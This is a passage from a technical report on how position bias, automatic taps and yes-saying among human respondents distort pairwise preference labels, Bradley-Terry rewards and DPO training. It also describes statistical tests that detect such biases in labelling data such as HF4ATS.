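The order also has to be balanced for each respondent. Suppose A's text comes second in half of all pairs, but in 60% of the biased respondent's pairs and 40% of the pairs of an unbiased respondent who labels just as many. A wins 55% of the biased respondent's comparisons and 50% of the unbiased respondent's, so it still wins 52.5% overall.

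When one text really is better, an unbalanced order also distorts the fitted sensitivity. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for ranking language models from other models' verdicts, gives an example with a true sensitivity of 1 and a position effect of 1 in favour of the first response. When the better response comes first in only 40% of the comparisons, the fitted sensitivity is 0.528. If it comes first in 60%, the same calculation gives about 1.08, which is slightly too high. An even split gives about 0.80, which is still too low.

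### Balanced order

To see why balancing doesn't fully solve the problem, let $x$ be the amount by which text A's score exceeds text B's. The respondent chooses A with probability $\sigma(\gamma x + b)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(\gamma x - b)$ when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, A's overall chance of winning is

$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\gamma x + b) + \sigma(\gamma x - b)\right]$$

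At $x = 0$ the two probabilities add up to 1, so $m(0)$ is one half. Balancing therefore removes the false gap between equally good texts.

The slope is another matter. The curve $\sigma$ rises at a rate of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is steepest at a probability of 50%. An unbiased respondent who compares two nearly equal texts is at this steepest point, where a small improvement in one text changes their choices the most. A biased respondent is on a flatter part of the curve in both orders, high up in one and low down in the other. The curve is equally steep at these two points, so

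$$m'(0) = \gamma\,\sigma(b)\,(1 - \sigma(b))$$

Bradley-Terry scores are on the log-odds scale. Around 50%, log-odds change four times as fast as probabilities, and $\sigma(b)$ equals $(1+D)/2$. The slope on the log-odds scale is therefore

$$4\gamma \cdot \frac{1+D}{2} \cdot \frac{1-D}{2} = \gamma\,(1 - D^2)$$

Liu and colleagues show that when two responses are nearly equal in quality, a fit without $b$ multiplies the sensitivity by $1 - D^2$. In their example, a judge chooses the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, so $D$ is 0.8 and 36% of the sensitivity remains.

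Suppose a respondent with this bias and a sensitivity of 1 compares texts A and B, and A's score is 0.5 higher. They choose A 93.7% of the time when it comes first and 15.5% when it comes second, an average of 54.6%. An unbiased respondent would choose A 62% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the biased choices therefore gives a gap of 0.18 instead of 0.5.

Mild biases do little harm when the order is balanced, because the factor contains the square of $D$. If a respondent chooses one position 55% of the time, 99% of the slope remains. With an unbalanced order, the false gap is roughly proportional to $D$ itself, so even a mild bias has a noticeable effect.

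Swap-and-average, which shows a pair in both orders and averages the answers, doesn't restore the slope because it gives the same flattened curve, $m(x)$. Cai and colleagues point out that averaging the log-odds would work. In the example, the log-odds of choosing A are 2.70 in one order and −1.70 in the other, which average to the true 0.5. But a single tap has no finite log-odds, so a team would need many answers to each pair in each order, or a model that estimates $b$ from all the pairs together.

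Perception researchers ran into this problem earlier. In a typical experiment, a person says which of two sounds lasted longer, and the steepness of their response curve measures how well they can tell the durations apart. *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* (2011) discusses Ulrich and Vorberg's warning that fitting one curve to the answers from both presentation orders can seriously distort this measure. Ulrich and Vorberg fitted a separate curve for each order.

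The shrinkage is weaker for larger gaps. For the respondent who chooses the first text 90% of the time when the texts are equal:

| True score gap | Gap fitted to that pair alone | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 47% |
| 4 | 2.56 | 64% |

If A is 2 better than B and B is 2 better than C, the fitted gaps for those two pairs are 0.93 each, which sum to 1.86, but the fitted gap between A and C is 2.56. No single set of scores can fit all three. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens for almost any scores, though they add that the best compromise can still be close. For a single respondent, at least, the better text always wins more than half of its comparisons, so the texts stay in the right order.

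### Automatic taps

The analysis so far has treated the bias as a steady pull on every choice. A respondent might instead judge most pairs properly and automatically tap the second text on the rest. Two theories of perception differ in a similar way. According to *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, signal detection theory treats response bias as a shift in the criterion for answering, while high-threshold theory treats it as guessing.

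For preference labels, Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, describe workers who answer from quality with some probability and otherwise react only to things like position. In the simplest version, a share $\lambda$ of answers (the lapse rate) always goes to the second text. With balanced order, A's chance of winning is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(\gamma x) + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

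The log-odds slope near equal quality is $\gamma(1-\lambda)$. Between equally good texts, $D = -\lambda$, so lapses multiply the slope by $1 - |D|$. A steady pull that produces the same lean is less harmful because it multiplies the slope by $1 - D^2$.

A steady pull toward one position decides a choice only when the respondent's impression at that moment is weak, whereas an automatic tap overrides strong impressions too. In the terms of *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, lapses such as these taps compress the response curve vertically, so even a huge difference in quality can't raise the probability of the right answer to 100%. A position effect shifts the curve sideways, and a large enough difference can overcome it.

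| Chance of choosing the second of two equal texts | Slope left with a steady pull | Slope left with automatic taps |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 63.35% | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The 63.35% row matches HF4ATS, where respondents with intellectual disabilities chose the left-hand text 36.65% of the time. If the pairs were nearly equal in quality, $D$ is $0.3665 - 0.6335$, or −0.267. A steady pull toward the right-hand text would have reduced the slope by 7%, and automatic taps would have reduced it by 27%.

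For convenience, this calculation assumes that the two texts in each pair are nearly equal in quality, and the answer depends on that assumption. A steady pull has less effect on pairs where one text is obviously better, so if there were many such pairs, the pull must have been stronger to produce the same left-hand rate. If an unbiased respondent would have chosen the better text 80% of the time in every pair, $D$ would have to be about −0.39, and the factor near equal quality would be 0.84. The lapse calculation doesn't change, because automatic taps don't depend on quality.

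Very easy pairs could distinguish between the two explanations. If an unbiased respondent would choose the easier text 95% of the time and that text is on the left, then with $D = -0.267$ a respondent with a steady pull would still choose it 92% of the time, but one who taps automatically would choose it only 70%.

Both models assume that sensitivity is the same in either order, which may be wrong. Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues combined experiments in which people compared a fixed stimulus with a varying one (*Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, 2024). People could usually tell the two apart better when the fixed stimulus came first. One explanation is that they give the two positions different weights. If a reader gives more weight to the second text, perhaps because they have partly forgotten the first, they will favour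 the second when both texts are easier than usual and the first when both are harder. A constant $b$ can't describe a bias that changes direction in this way. The experiments used stimuli such as durations and brightness, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to reading.

### When only some respondents are biased

A few strongly biased respondents could also have produced the HF4ATS rate. Suppose 30% of respondents choose the second of two equal texts 94.5% of the time, and the rest have no bias. Together they choose the second text

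$$0.3 \times 0.945 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.6335$$

of the time, which is the observed figure. Each biased respondent has a $D$ of −0.89, so their own slope falls to $1 - 0.89^2$, about a fifth. The others keep all of theirs. If everyone has the same underlying sensitivity and labels the same number of pairs, the pooled slope is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.21$, or 0.76 of its true size. That is much closer to the lapse figure of 0.73 than to the 0.93 for a bias that everyone shares, even though nobody in this example taps automatically.

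The general rule is that pooled labels keep a share of the slope equal to

$$1 - \overline{D}^2 - \text{Var}(D)$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average of $D$ over respondents and $\text{Var}(D)$ is its variance. Differences between people therefore cost slope on top of the average lean. If half the group chooses the first of two equal texts 90% of the time and the other half chooses the second 90% of the time, the average lean is zero and the pooled slope is still only 0.36. So, for nearly equal pairs, a group's left-hand rate of 36.65% shows only that at most 93% of the slope survived.

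Pooled data can also suggest the wrong kind of bias. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows that mixing choices made under different biases produces a curve that seems to contain lapses. There, earlier decisions change the bias from one decision to the next, but averaging over people with different position effects has the same consequence.

### Fewer useful labels

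Suppose a team knows a respondent's position effect exactly and includes it in the model. The fitted slope then has the right size on average, but it is less precise than it would be with an unbiased respondent. In a logistic model, the information that a label carries about the score gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first text. (This measures how precisely the labels determine a gap, so it differs from the bits used earlier to compare designs.) For equally good texts,

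$$p(1-p) = \frac{1 - D^2}{4}$$

An unbiased respondent's label has an information of 1/4. The information per label therefore falls by the same factor as the slope, and even a perfect correction needs $1/(1-D^2)$ times as many labels. For the respondent who chooses one position 90% of the time, this is 2.8 times as many. At a minute per pair, an unbiased respondent gives 100 labels in an hour and 40 minutes, while this respondent needs about four hours and 40 minutes to supply the same information.

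Not recording the order makes this much worse. If a team shows each pair once in random order and saves only the winner, the information is multiplied by $(1-D^2)^2$. The same respondent would have to give 7.7 times as many labels to make up for this, and the team would still need to get $D$ from another source to undo the shrinkage.

With automatic taps and a known lapse rate $\lambda$, the labels keep a fraction $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ of their information. For the HF4ATS rate this is 0.58, so the team would need about 1.7 times as many labels, compared with 1.08 times for a steady pull. The fraction would be even lower if the automatic taps went to random sides, because a tap on the left is certain to be sincere only when every automatic tap goes to the right.

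### Pooled rewards and DPO

If everyone agrees about which texts are easier, pooling biased and unbiased respondents only shrinks the reward differences. If they disagree, pooling can also change which text gets the higher reward. Suppose half the labels come from unbiased respondents who find text A easier by 0.5 log-odds, and half from people who find text B easier by the same amount but choose the first of two equal texts 90% of the time. With balanced order, the unbiased group chooses A 62% of the time and the biased group chooses B 54.6% of the time. Overall, A wins 54% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. The biased group would have to supply about 73% of the labels for the two texts to tie.

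Nobody decided to give the unbiased group more influence. It happens because their choices follow quality more closely, and the same goes for any other cause of inconsistency. A team that merged the two groups' labels in HF4ATS would give each label from a respondent with an intellectual disability about a third of the pull of an expert's label. (This uses the average kappas of 0.07 and 0.57, and assumes that pull is proportional to the square root of kappa.)

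Some methods increase the imbalance by design. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate each worker's sensitivity together with the rewards, and weight the worker's wins and losses by it. This is reasonable when inconsistent answers come from spammers, but the model has no position term, so it underestimates the sensitivity of position-biased respondents. If bias has cut a respondent's fitted sensitivity to 0.36, their choices are already closer to 50:50, and the method also multiplies the weight of each choice by 0.36. Their influence on the rewards falls to roughly 13%. An older method, Crowd-BT, can reduce it further. Bugakova and colleagues explain that it treats position-biased workers as random and so gets no information from their answers.

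DPO has the same problem with pooled labels. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that when people's tastes differ, DPO ranks responses by their average chance of winning a comparison and not by their average reward. They give an example with two equally common types of user:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
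| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward, but DPO ranks response 1 above it. Halving everyone's sensitivity, or how closely their choices follow their tastes, reverses DPO's ranking of the two even though nobody's tastes have changed. Position bias also makes choices follow tastes less closely, so it could change a DPO ranking in either direction.

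DPO also turns score gaps into changes in the language model's behaviour. At the optimum, the trained model's log-probability ratio between two texts differs from the frozen copy's by the fitted gap divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a true gap of 0.5 should multiply the odds of the better text by $e^5$, about 150, but the shrunken gap of 0.18 multiplies them by only about 6. The false gap of 0.20 from the unbalanced order multiplies the odds by about 7 in favour of a text that is no better. Real training usually stops before the optimum, so these figures show relative sizes, not the changes a team should expect.

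Flatter labels therefore act like a larger $\beta$. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy, divided by the amount of noise in people's choices. Standard DPO sets the noise to 1. If the labels have only 36% of the expected slope, training with $\beta = 0.1$ gives roughly the same result as training on clean labels with $\beta = 0.28$.

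Lowering $\beta$ to 0.036 would undo the average shrinkage, but it would also enlarge any false gaps, and it couldn't restore the balance between respondents. $\beta$ also affects the size of each training step, which limits how far the team can lower it. In one of Kruzhilov's experiments, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.002 moved the trained model further from the frozen copy, as expected. At 0.0005, the training steps were so small that the model stayed close to the copy.

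### Yes-saying

When the interviewer asks "Is A better than B?", yes-saying works like a position effect in favour of the text named as better. Let $v$ be the pull towards "yes":

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \gamma\,(s_A - s_B) + v$$

The earlier results apply here too. If a respondent says "yes" to 75% of such questions about equally good texts, and the team asks about A in 60% of them and B in the rest, A gets the same false lead of 0.20. Naming each text equally often removes the lead but leaves the slope at $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is now the chance of "yes" minus the chance of "no". Nay-saying is a negative $v$ and distorts the reward by the same amount.

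The pull towards "yes" can also combine with a position effect. A respondent might have a recency bias of $b = -1.10$ and an equally strong pull towards "yes", $v = 1.10$. When asked "Is the first text easier?" about two equally easy texts, they would say "yes" half the time, because the two biases cancel. If the question were "Is the second text easier?", they would say "yes" 90% of the time, because both biases favour the second text. A team that used only the first wording would conclude that this respondent has no bias.

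In labels on single texts, such as answers to "Is this text easy?", there is no second text to compare with:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \gamma\,s + v$$

Here $v$ is the respondent's intercept, which raises their chance of saying "yes" to every text. It doesn't distort comparisons between texts if the model estimates it for each person, but if the model leaves it out, texts that happened to be rated by yes-sayers get higher scores. Suppose 20 people rate a text and 10 of them call it easy. If five people who always say "yes" also rate it, the share rises from 50% to 60%, and the text scores 0.41 higher than an identical text that those five never saw. KTO is vulnerable to this error because its reference level is the same for all respondents.

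A respondent who always says "yes" gives no information about which text is easier, so no correction can recover a preference from those labels. In the formula for information, $p$ is 1, so $p(1-p)$ is 0. If the model includes an intercept for this respondent, the intercept's best-fitting value grows without limit, the predicted chance of "yes" approaches 100% for every text, and the labels stop affecting the scores.

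A lenient reader and a yes-sayer can have the same intercept, so an intercept can't show why someone says "yes" so often. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fitted an intercept and a slope for each of the clinicians who rated possible answers to questions about mental healthcare. The paper assumes that most of the differences between raters are legitimate, since some experts are stricter than others. The answer that the question's author preferred always ranked in the top three of five with these terms in the model, but sometimes ranked lower without them. Whether a high intercept comes from leniency or yes-saying doesn't matter for ranking texts, but it does if the team wants to know whether a text is easy enough to publish.

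## Testing the data for bias

The harm from a position effect depends on its size, which a team has to estimate from its own labels. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because a failure there, such as display order missing from the data, makes the later checks impossible.

### Confirming that the display order is in the file

A file that records only the winner and the loser cannot be used to test for position bias. Relabelling the preferred response as "A" causes the same problem, as Liu and colleagues point out, because it removes the position information needed to estimate the bias. "A" then wins every comparison, whether the respondent read carefully or always tapped on the right. If the first column wins 100% of the time, someone has probably re-sorted the data. The labelling tool's logs may still contain the original order, but if they don't, no statistical method can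 recover it.

The saved order can also be wrong. A tool might shuffle the two texts just before displaying them but save the order from before the shuffle, which would make a strong habit of choosing one side look like random choice. To test for this, a staff member can tap the right-hand button on 20 trial pairs and check whether the file contains 20 right-hand choices.

The team should also count how often the longer text, and each model's text, appeared on the right. In 200 pairs with random sides, the longer text will usually be on the right between 86 and 114 times. A count well outside that range means side and content are correlated, so a lean to the right could reflect a preference for longer texts.

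Testing for bias with repeated pairs requires a record of the order in which the two options appeared each time. Teams often remove the repeats when they clean their data. Gao and colleagues, for example, kept only one label per pair and group for training, which is partly why the public HF4ATS release is larger than the training set. Anyone testing those respondents for bias should therefore start from the full release.

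### The share of first choices for each respondent

If the order of the two texts is random, someone who ignores position will choose the first about half the time. A respondent who chooses it in 80 of 200 pairs has a share of 40%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 47%. The interval excludes 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a team that tests 15 unbiased respondents has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. An interval that only just excludes 50% therefore doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to look at the person's other answers.

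The interval for the whole group has to allow for each person supplying many labels. In the earlier example, three of the 12 respondents always choose the second text, and the group chooses the first text 37.5% of the time. If each person labels 250 pairs, treating the 3,000 labels as independent gives an interval from 36% to 39%. That is too narrow, because the labels come from only 12 people, and a different 12 might have included one person who always chooses the second text, or six. An interval based on how much the share of first-text choices varies among the 12 people runs from 23% to 52%.

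The wide interval includes 50% even though three of the 12 respondents are plainly biased. The interval concerns whether people like these lean to one position on average. Only the personal shares can show whether this dataset contains biased respondents, so an interval that includes 50% doesn't mean the labels are fine.

The bootstrap can also allow for clustering by redrawing respondents at random, with replacement, each with all their labels, and recalculating the result many times. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used it for agreement between annotators, which was 66.2%, with an interval from 61.8% to 70.7%. With only a dozen respondents, a bootstrap interval tends to be somewhat too narrow, so an interval calculated from the spread of personal shares using the *t* distribution is safer.

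Testing only group figures can also miss biases in individuals. *Analysis of Positional Bias Within Multiple Stimulus Without Replacement Preference Assessments* examined how 19 young children with autism chose from several items laid out together. It measured side and centre bias in four ways and found little bias in the group as a whole, although the children differed in how biased they were.

An uneven split between options A and B is evidence of position bias only if their order was random. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, every annotator chose option A more often than B, in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. That could be a shared position bias, but it would also happen if the better item was more often labelled A.

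A balanced share of left and right taps doesn't rule out a habit, because someone who always alternates sides also taps each side half the time. The team can catch this by counting how often each tap lands on the same side as the one before. If the options are randomly assigned to sides, a respondent who follows the content will repeat a side about half the time, whereas one who alternates never will.

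### Repeat pairs split by order

When a person is shown a pair again, the texts are either on the same sides as before or swapped. The team should calculate agreement separately for each case, because pooling them can make a habit of always choosing the same side look like guessing.

| Respondent | Same text again, sides unchanged | Same text again, sides swapped | Half of each, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
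| Always taps on the right | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Taps at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has no preference, taps on the right 75% of the time | 62.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Chooses the easier text 80% of the time, no side bias | 68% | 68% | 68% |

The first three respondents all have a pooled kappa of about 0. Only the split distinguishes them.

Let $p_1$ be the chance that a respondent chooses text A when it comes first, and $p_2$ the chance when it comes second. With each order equally common, the agreement with sides unchanged exceeds the agreement with sides swapped by

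$$(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

The split detects extreme habits well but mild ones poorly, because the difference is squared. Someone who always taps on the right has a gap of 100 percentage points, which is obvious after a handful of repeats. Someone who chooses the right-hand text 63% of the time when the texts are equal has a gap of only 7 points, and with 21 repeats of each kind, the standard error of that gap is about 15 points.

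If the screen has an "I can't choose" button, 50% is no longer the right benchmark for chance. *mimeo* (2026) makes this point about AI judges that can declare a tie, because their expected agreement depends on how often each judge uses wins, losses and ties. Suppose a respondent pays no attention to the texts and taps right 50% of the time, left 30% and "I can't choose" 20%. They will give the same verdict twice in 38% of repeats with unchanged sides and in 34% with swapped sides. An agreement of 45% would then be better than chance, even though it is below 50%.

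#### Memory of the earlier answer

People may also remember a pair and repeat their earlier choice to be consistent. For this reason, *FiRE* (2026), a paper on evaluating machine translation, tested AI evaluators for position bias but not its human annotators. Memory would raise agreement between the two orders and hide some of the bias.

A team can leave more time between the two showings, so giving up on the test seems too cautious. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Consistency was low when they had originally called one response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" response. Evidently, people comparing similar texts can contradict themselves often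 without any response bias.

If agreement is much higher for repeats ten minutes apart than for repeats on another day, people may be remembering their first answers over the short gap, or they may really have changed their minds over the longer one. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Estimating the position effect from swapped pairs

The repeats with swapped sides also provide an estimate of the position effect $b$ that doesn't depend on how good the texts are. Suppose a respondent sees 40 pairs once in each order:

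| Result over the two showings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same text both times | 20 |
| Second position both times | 18 |
| First position both times | 2 |

The respondent chose the same text in both orders for half of the pairs, so the kappa is 0. But the choices in the other 20 pairs, which followed position, were far from random, because the respondent chose the second position in 18 of them. If neither position had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,500 tries.

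To turn the counts into an estimate, let $x$ be the respondent's preference for text A over text B, in log-odds. When A comes first, the odds of choosing the first position are $e^{x+b}$. When B comes first, they are $e^{-x+b}$. If the two answers are independent, multiplying these odds gives the chance of choosing the first position twice, divided by the chance of choosing the second position twice:

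$$\frac{P(\text{first twice})}{P(\text{second twice})} = e^{x+b} \cdot e^{-x+b} = e^{2b}$$

The preference $x$ cancels. Some pairs can be easy and others hard, and the ratio is still the same. The estimate is therefore

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{18} = -1.10$$

and its approximate standard error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{18}} = 0.37$$

This is the same bias as in the earlier examples, where the respondent chooses the second of two equally good texts 75% of the time ($D = -0.5$). The 95% interval for $b$ runs from −1.83 to −0.37, so the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 86%. The estimate is this uncertain even with 40 pairs shown in both orders, which take 80 minutes at a minute per judgment.

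The overall share of first-position choices would have made the bias look smaller. The respondent chose the first position in 24 of the 80 showings, twice in each of two pairs and once in each of the 20 pairs where they chose the same text both times. That is 30%, which suggests a $D$ of −0.4. Pairs in which the respondent has a clear preference move the share toward 50%, because choosing the same text both times means choosing each position once.

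The 20 pairs in which the same text was chosen twice contain no information about $b$. They are also weaker evidence of real preferences than they seem, because a respondent with this bias and no preferences would choose the same text twice in about 15 of 40 pairs by chance.

#### When one count is zero

If the respondent never chooses the first position twice, the formula gives minus infinity. Liu and colleagues had this problem with AI judges that nearly always chose the same position, and they used a standard correction that keeps the estimate finite. For pairs shown once in each order, it amounts to adding one half to each count. With counts of 0 and 20,

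$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{20.5} = -1.86$$

This should be read as "large", since the data would fit almost any stronger bias as well.

#### Steady pull or automatic taps

The derivation assumes that position adds the same amount to the log-odds in every pair. Automatic taps violate this assumption, which helps in detecting them. Suppose a respondent taps the second text automatically half the time and otherwise chooses by content. The formula then gives −1.10 for equally good texts, as in the example, and about −1.88 for pairs where an unbiased person would choose the easier text 95% of the time.

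A team can therefore estimate $b$ separately for close pairs and obvious ones. If the estimates are similar, a steady pull is more likely. If the pull seems much stronger on obvious pairs, the respondent is probably tapping automatically some of the time. The comparison needs a lot of data, because respondents rarely choose the first position twice on an obvious pair.

### Which comparisons make the position effect identifiable

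A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it would fit unlimited data. In *DIAL*, Cai and colleagues give a condition for identifiability that depends only on which items respondents compared and the order of the items in each pair. It covers designs in which no pair appears in both orders.

Take three texts, A, B and C. Suppose A always comes before B, and B always comes before C, and a respondent chooses the first text 73% of the time in both comparisons. That is a log-odds of 1, and at least two explanations fit perfectly:

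- The respondent has no position bias, and the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.
- All three texts are equally good, and the respondent has a position effect of 1.

More labels on the same two comparisons would not distinguish the two explanations, but comparing A with C would. With A first, the explanation without bias predicts a log-odds of 2, so the respondent should choose A 88% of the time. The explanation with bias again predicts 73%.

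The third comparison helps because it completes a cycle from A to B to C and back to A. If you add up the log-odds of preferring the text you leave to the text you reach at each step, the score differences cancel, since $(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0$. The sum is then $b$ multiplied by a count that adds 1 for each step on which the text you leave came first and subtracts 1 for each step on which it came second. If the count isn't zero, the sum determines $b$.

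| Comparisons | Count around the cycle | Can the labels determine $b$? |
|---|---|---|
| A before B, B before C | No cycle | No |
| A before B, B before C, A before C | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | Yes |
| A before B, B before C, C before A | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Yes |
| A before B, then B before A | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |
| A before B, then A before B again | 1 − 1 = 0 | No |

Three steps of plus or minus one always add up to an odd number, so a triangle works whatever order each pair is shown in. A pair shown both ways is the shortest useful cycle. Going from A to B and back counts 2, which gives the $2b$ in the swapped-pair formula. A square can fail because its steps can cancel. If A comes before B and D, and both come before C, the count around the square is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

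The full condition also requires the comparisons to link all the items, directly or through other items, so that their scores are on one scale. Cai and colleagues caution that even then, a finite set of labels may not give a finite estimate, for example when a respondent always taps the same side.

Each pair in HF4ATS came from a different source sentence, so in general no text appears in more than one pair. If every text has its own unknown score, the comparisons form thousands of separate links with no triangles, and the only useful cycles are repeats of the same pair in swapped order. The overall rate of choosing the left-hand text is still good evidence of bias, because sides were assigned at random, so the left-hand and right-hand texts were equally good on average.

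A comparison of two models is easier to test for bias. If the team gives each model one score, every pair compares the same two items, and randomly choosing which side each model appears on soon produces both orders. This assumes that one model is better than the other by the same amount on every sentence.

### Reversed questions and clearly worse options

If the team collected labels by asking yes/no questions, it should also test for yes-saying. Reversed questions work here as they do in interviews, provided the texts stay in the same order both times. It is easier to ask truly opposite questions about paired texts than about opinions of a home or a job, because the two questions about the texts are opposites unless the texts are equally easy.

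The method for swapped pairs carries over. With $v$ as the pull towards "yes", the odds of "yes" are $e^{x+b+v}$ when the question names the first text and $e^{-x-b+v}$ when it names the second. Multiplying them removes both the preference and the position effect:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{number of double yeses}}{\text{number of double nos}}$$

With 12 double yeses and 3 double nos, $v$ is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.32. A respondent with this pull toward "yes" and no position bias would say "yes" 67% of the time when comparing two equally easy texts.

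Respondents who miss the reversal can also give double yeses, because they answer the second question as if it were the first. If the first question names the easier text in 70% of pairs, a person who misses the reversals but otherwise answers correctly gives more than twice as many double yeses as double nos. Choosing at random which text to name first prevents this imbalance, because missed reversals then produce double yeses and double nos equally often.

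Van Sonderen and colleagues distinguish reversals that use a word of opposite meaning from reversals that add "not". Negated questions are harder to understand, so asking "Is the first text not easier?" to detect yes-saying would add confusion. Asking "Is the second text easier?" reverses the question without a negation.

#### Pairs with one clearly worse option

A respondent who tends to choose the right-hand text on ordinary pairs may be unable to compare texts, or may just find the two versions equally good. Pairs with a large difference in quality help to distinguish these possibilities.

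In *Elimination of Position-Biased Responding in Individuals with Autism and Intellectual Disabilities*, Bourret, Iwata and colleagues (2012) gave five people with autism or other developmental disabilities paired-choice preference assessments using objects. All five mostly chose whatever was on one particular side. The researchers then ran training trials in which one option was known to be of lower quality, and the side bias disappeared for three of them.

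Those three, at least, could choose despite the habit. Five people are too few to say how common this is. The trials were also meant to change behaviour, so pairs of clearly unequal options may reduce the bias a team is trying to measure. The team can check for this by spreading these pairs through the session and comparing responses to ordinary pairs before and after the first few unequal ones.

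When the options are texts, the worse one has to be worse for the respondent, not only for an expert. A sentence with its words in scrambled order should qualify, and so should a long sentence full of technical terms paired with a short plain one. The team can first try the pairs with other people with intellectual disabilities.

Suppose a respondent who leans to the right gets ten such pairs, five with the better text on each side:

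| Better text on the right | Better text on the left | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct | Can do the task; the lean appears only on closer pairs |
| 5 of 5 correct | 0 of 5 correct | The habit overrides the text, or the person can't tell the texts apart |
| 2 or 3 of 5 correct | 2 or 3 of 5 correct | Guessing, or a misunderstanding of the task |

The middle row has two possible explanations. Asking the person a comprehension question, or to explain or point to a hard word, can help decide between them.

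Ten pairs are enough to detect these extremes but not milder habits. A respondent whose automatic taps produce a bias like the one in HF4ATS still chooses a clearly better left-hand text about 70% of the time. Even if all ten pairs had the better text on the left, this person would have a 38% chance of getting at least eight right.

When the two texts in a pair are identical, there is nothing to prefer, so the share of taps on the right-hand text measures the position effect directly. Only a few such pairs are practical, because respondents may reasonably think the tablet is broken.

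### What small samples can show

Consistency figures for individuals are less precise than they look. If both texts are equally likely to be chosen, kappa is $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the share of repeats with the same choice. For someone who answers at random, its standard error over $n$ repeats is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 42 repeats, about the number per person in HF4ATS, the standard error is 0.15, so someone who answers at random will usually have a kappa between −0.30 and 0.30. All ten kappas for respondents with intellectual disabilities fall in that range, though the largest, 0.300, is at the upper limit.

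That largest value is weaker evidence against random answering than it would be if only one person had been tested. Among ten people who all answer at random, the highest kappa would average about 0.24, and it would reach 0.30 in roughly one group in four. The average of 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.05, so its interval runs from −0.03 to 0.16. The data are consistent with a group whose choices did not depend on content, and also with one whose members chose the text they preferred about 70% of the time.

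The kappas also don't show that some of these respondents were more consistent than others. If all ten had the same true kappa, chance alone would give their values a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the actual figure is 0.11. The four people who went on to evaluate the trained models had the highest values, averaging 0.17. But if everyone's true kappa were 0.07, we would expect the highest four of ten to average about 0.21 by chance. The four may have been more consistent, but their kappas are poor evidence of it.

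The experts' kappas, by contrast, are all clearly above zero.

Measuring one person's kappa to within 0.1 would take about 400 repeats, or more than six and a half hours of labelling at a minute each, which is too much to ask of anyone. It is better to use a few repeats per person to identify extreme habits, and to combine respondents for finer estimates.

Estimates of $b$ have similar limits. If a person had a constant bias toward the second position, as strong as the HF4ATS average, the second position would win about three-quarters of the pairs in which they chose the same position in both orders. A team would need about 30 such pairs to have an 80% chance of a significant result. When the texts are nearly equal, just over half of swapped pairs would meet this condition, so the team would have to show about 55 pairs in both orders. Testing one person for a moderate bias would therefore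 take nearly two hours.

### Bias that changes with text length or tiredness

A single $b$ for each person is an average, and the pull may be stronger in some conditions. If it comes from forgetting the first text, it should grow with the length of the texts. If it comes from tiredness, it should grow during the session. To test for both, a team can let the position effect vary:

$$b = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{length of the two texts} + b_2 \times \text{minutes into the session}$$

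With few labels per person, comparing short pairs with long ones, and early labels with late ones, is simpler. Suppose ten respondents each label ten pairs in the first ten minutes and ten in the last. They choose the left-hand text in 45 of the 100 early pairs and 27 of the 100 late ones, a drop of 18 percentage points. The unit of analysis is again the person, not the label. If the ten individual drops have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the average drop runs from about 4 to 32 points.

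Swapped pairs are less useful for detecting tiredness. If one showing comes early in the session and the other late, the formula gives a valid average of the early and late position effects but doesn't show how the effect changed. To see the change, the team would have to place both showings in the same part of the session, which makes the respondent more likely to remember the pair.

A bias that grows with text length may arise because respondents forget the first text, or because they stop reading halfway through and choose by habit. Response times can help distinguish the two. Someone who chooses between two 30-word sentences in two seconds hasn't had time to read both, so forgetting doesn't explain the choice.

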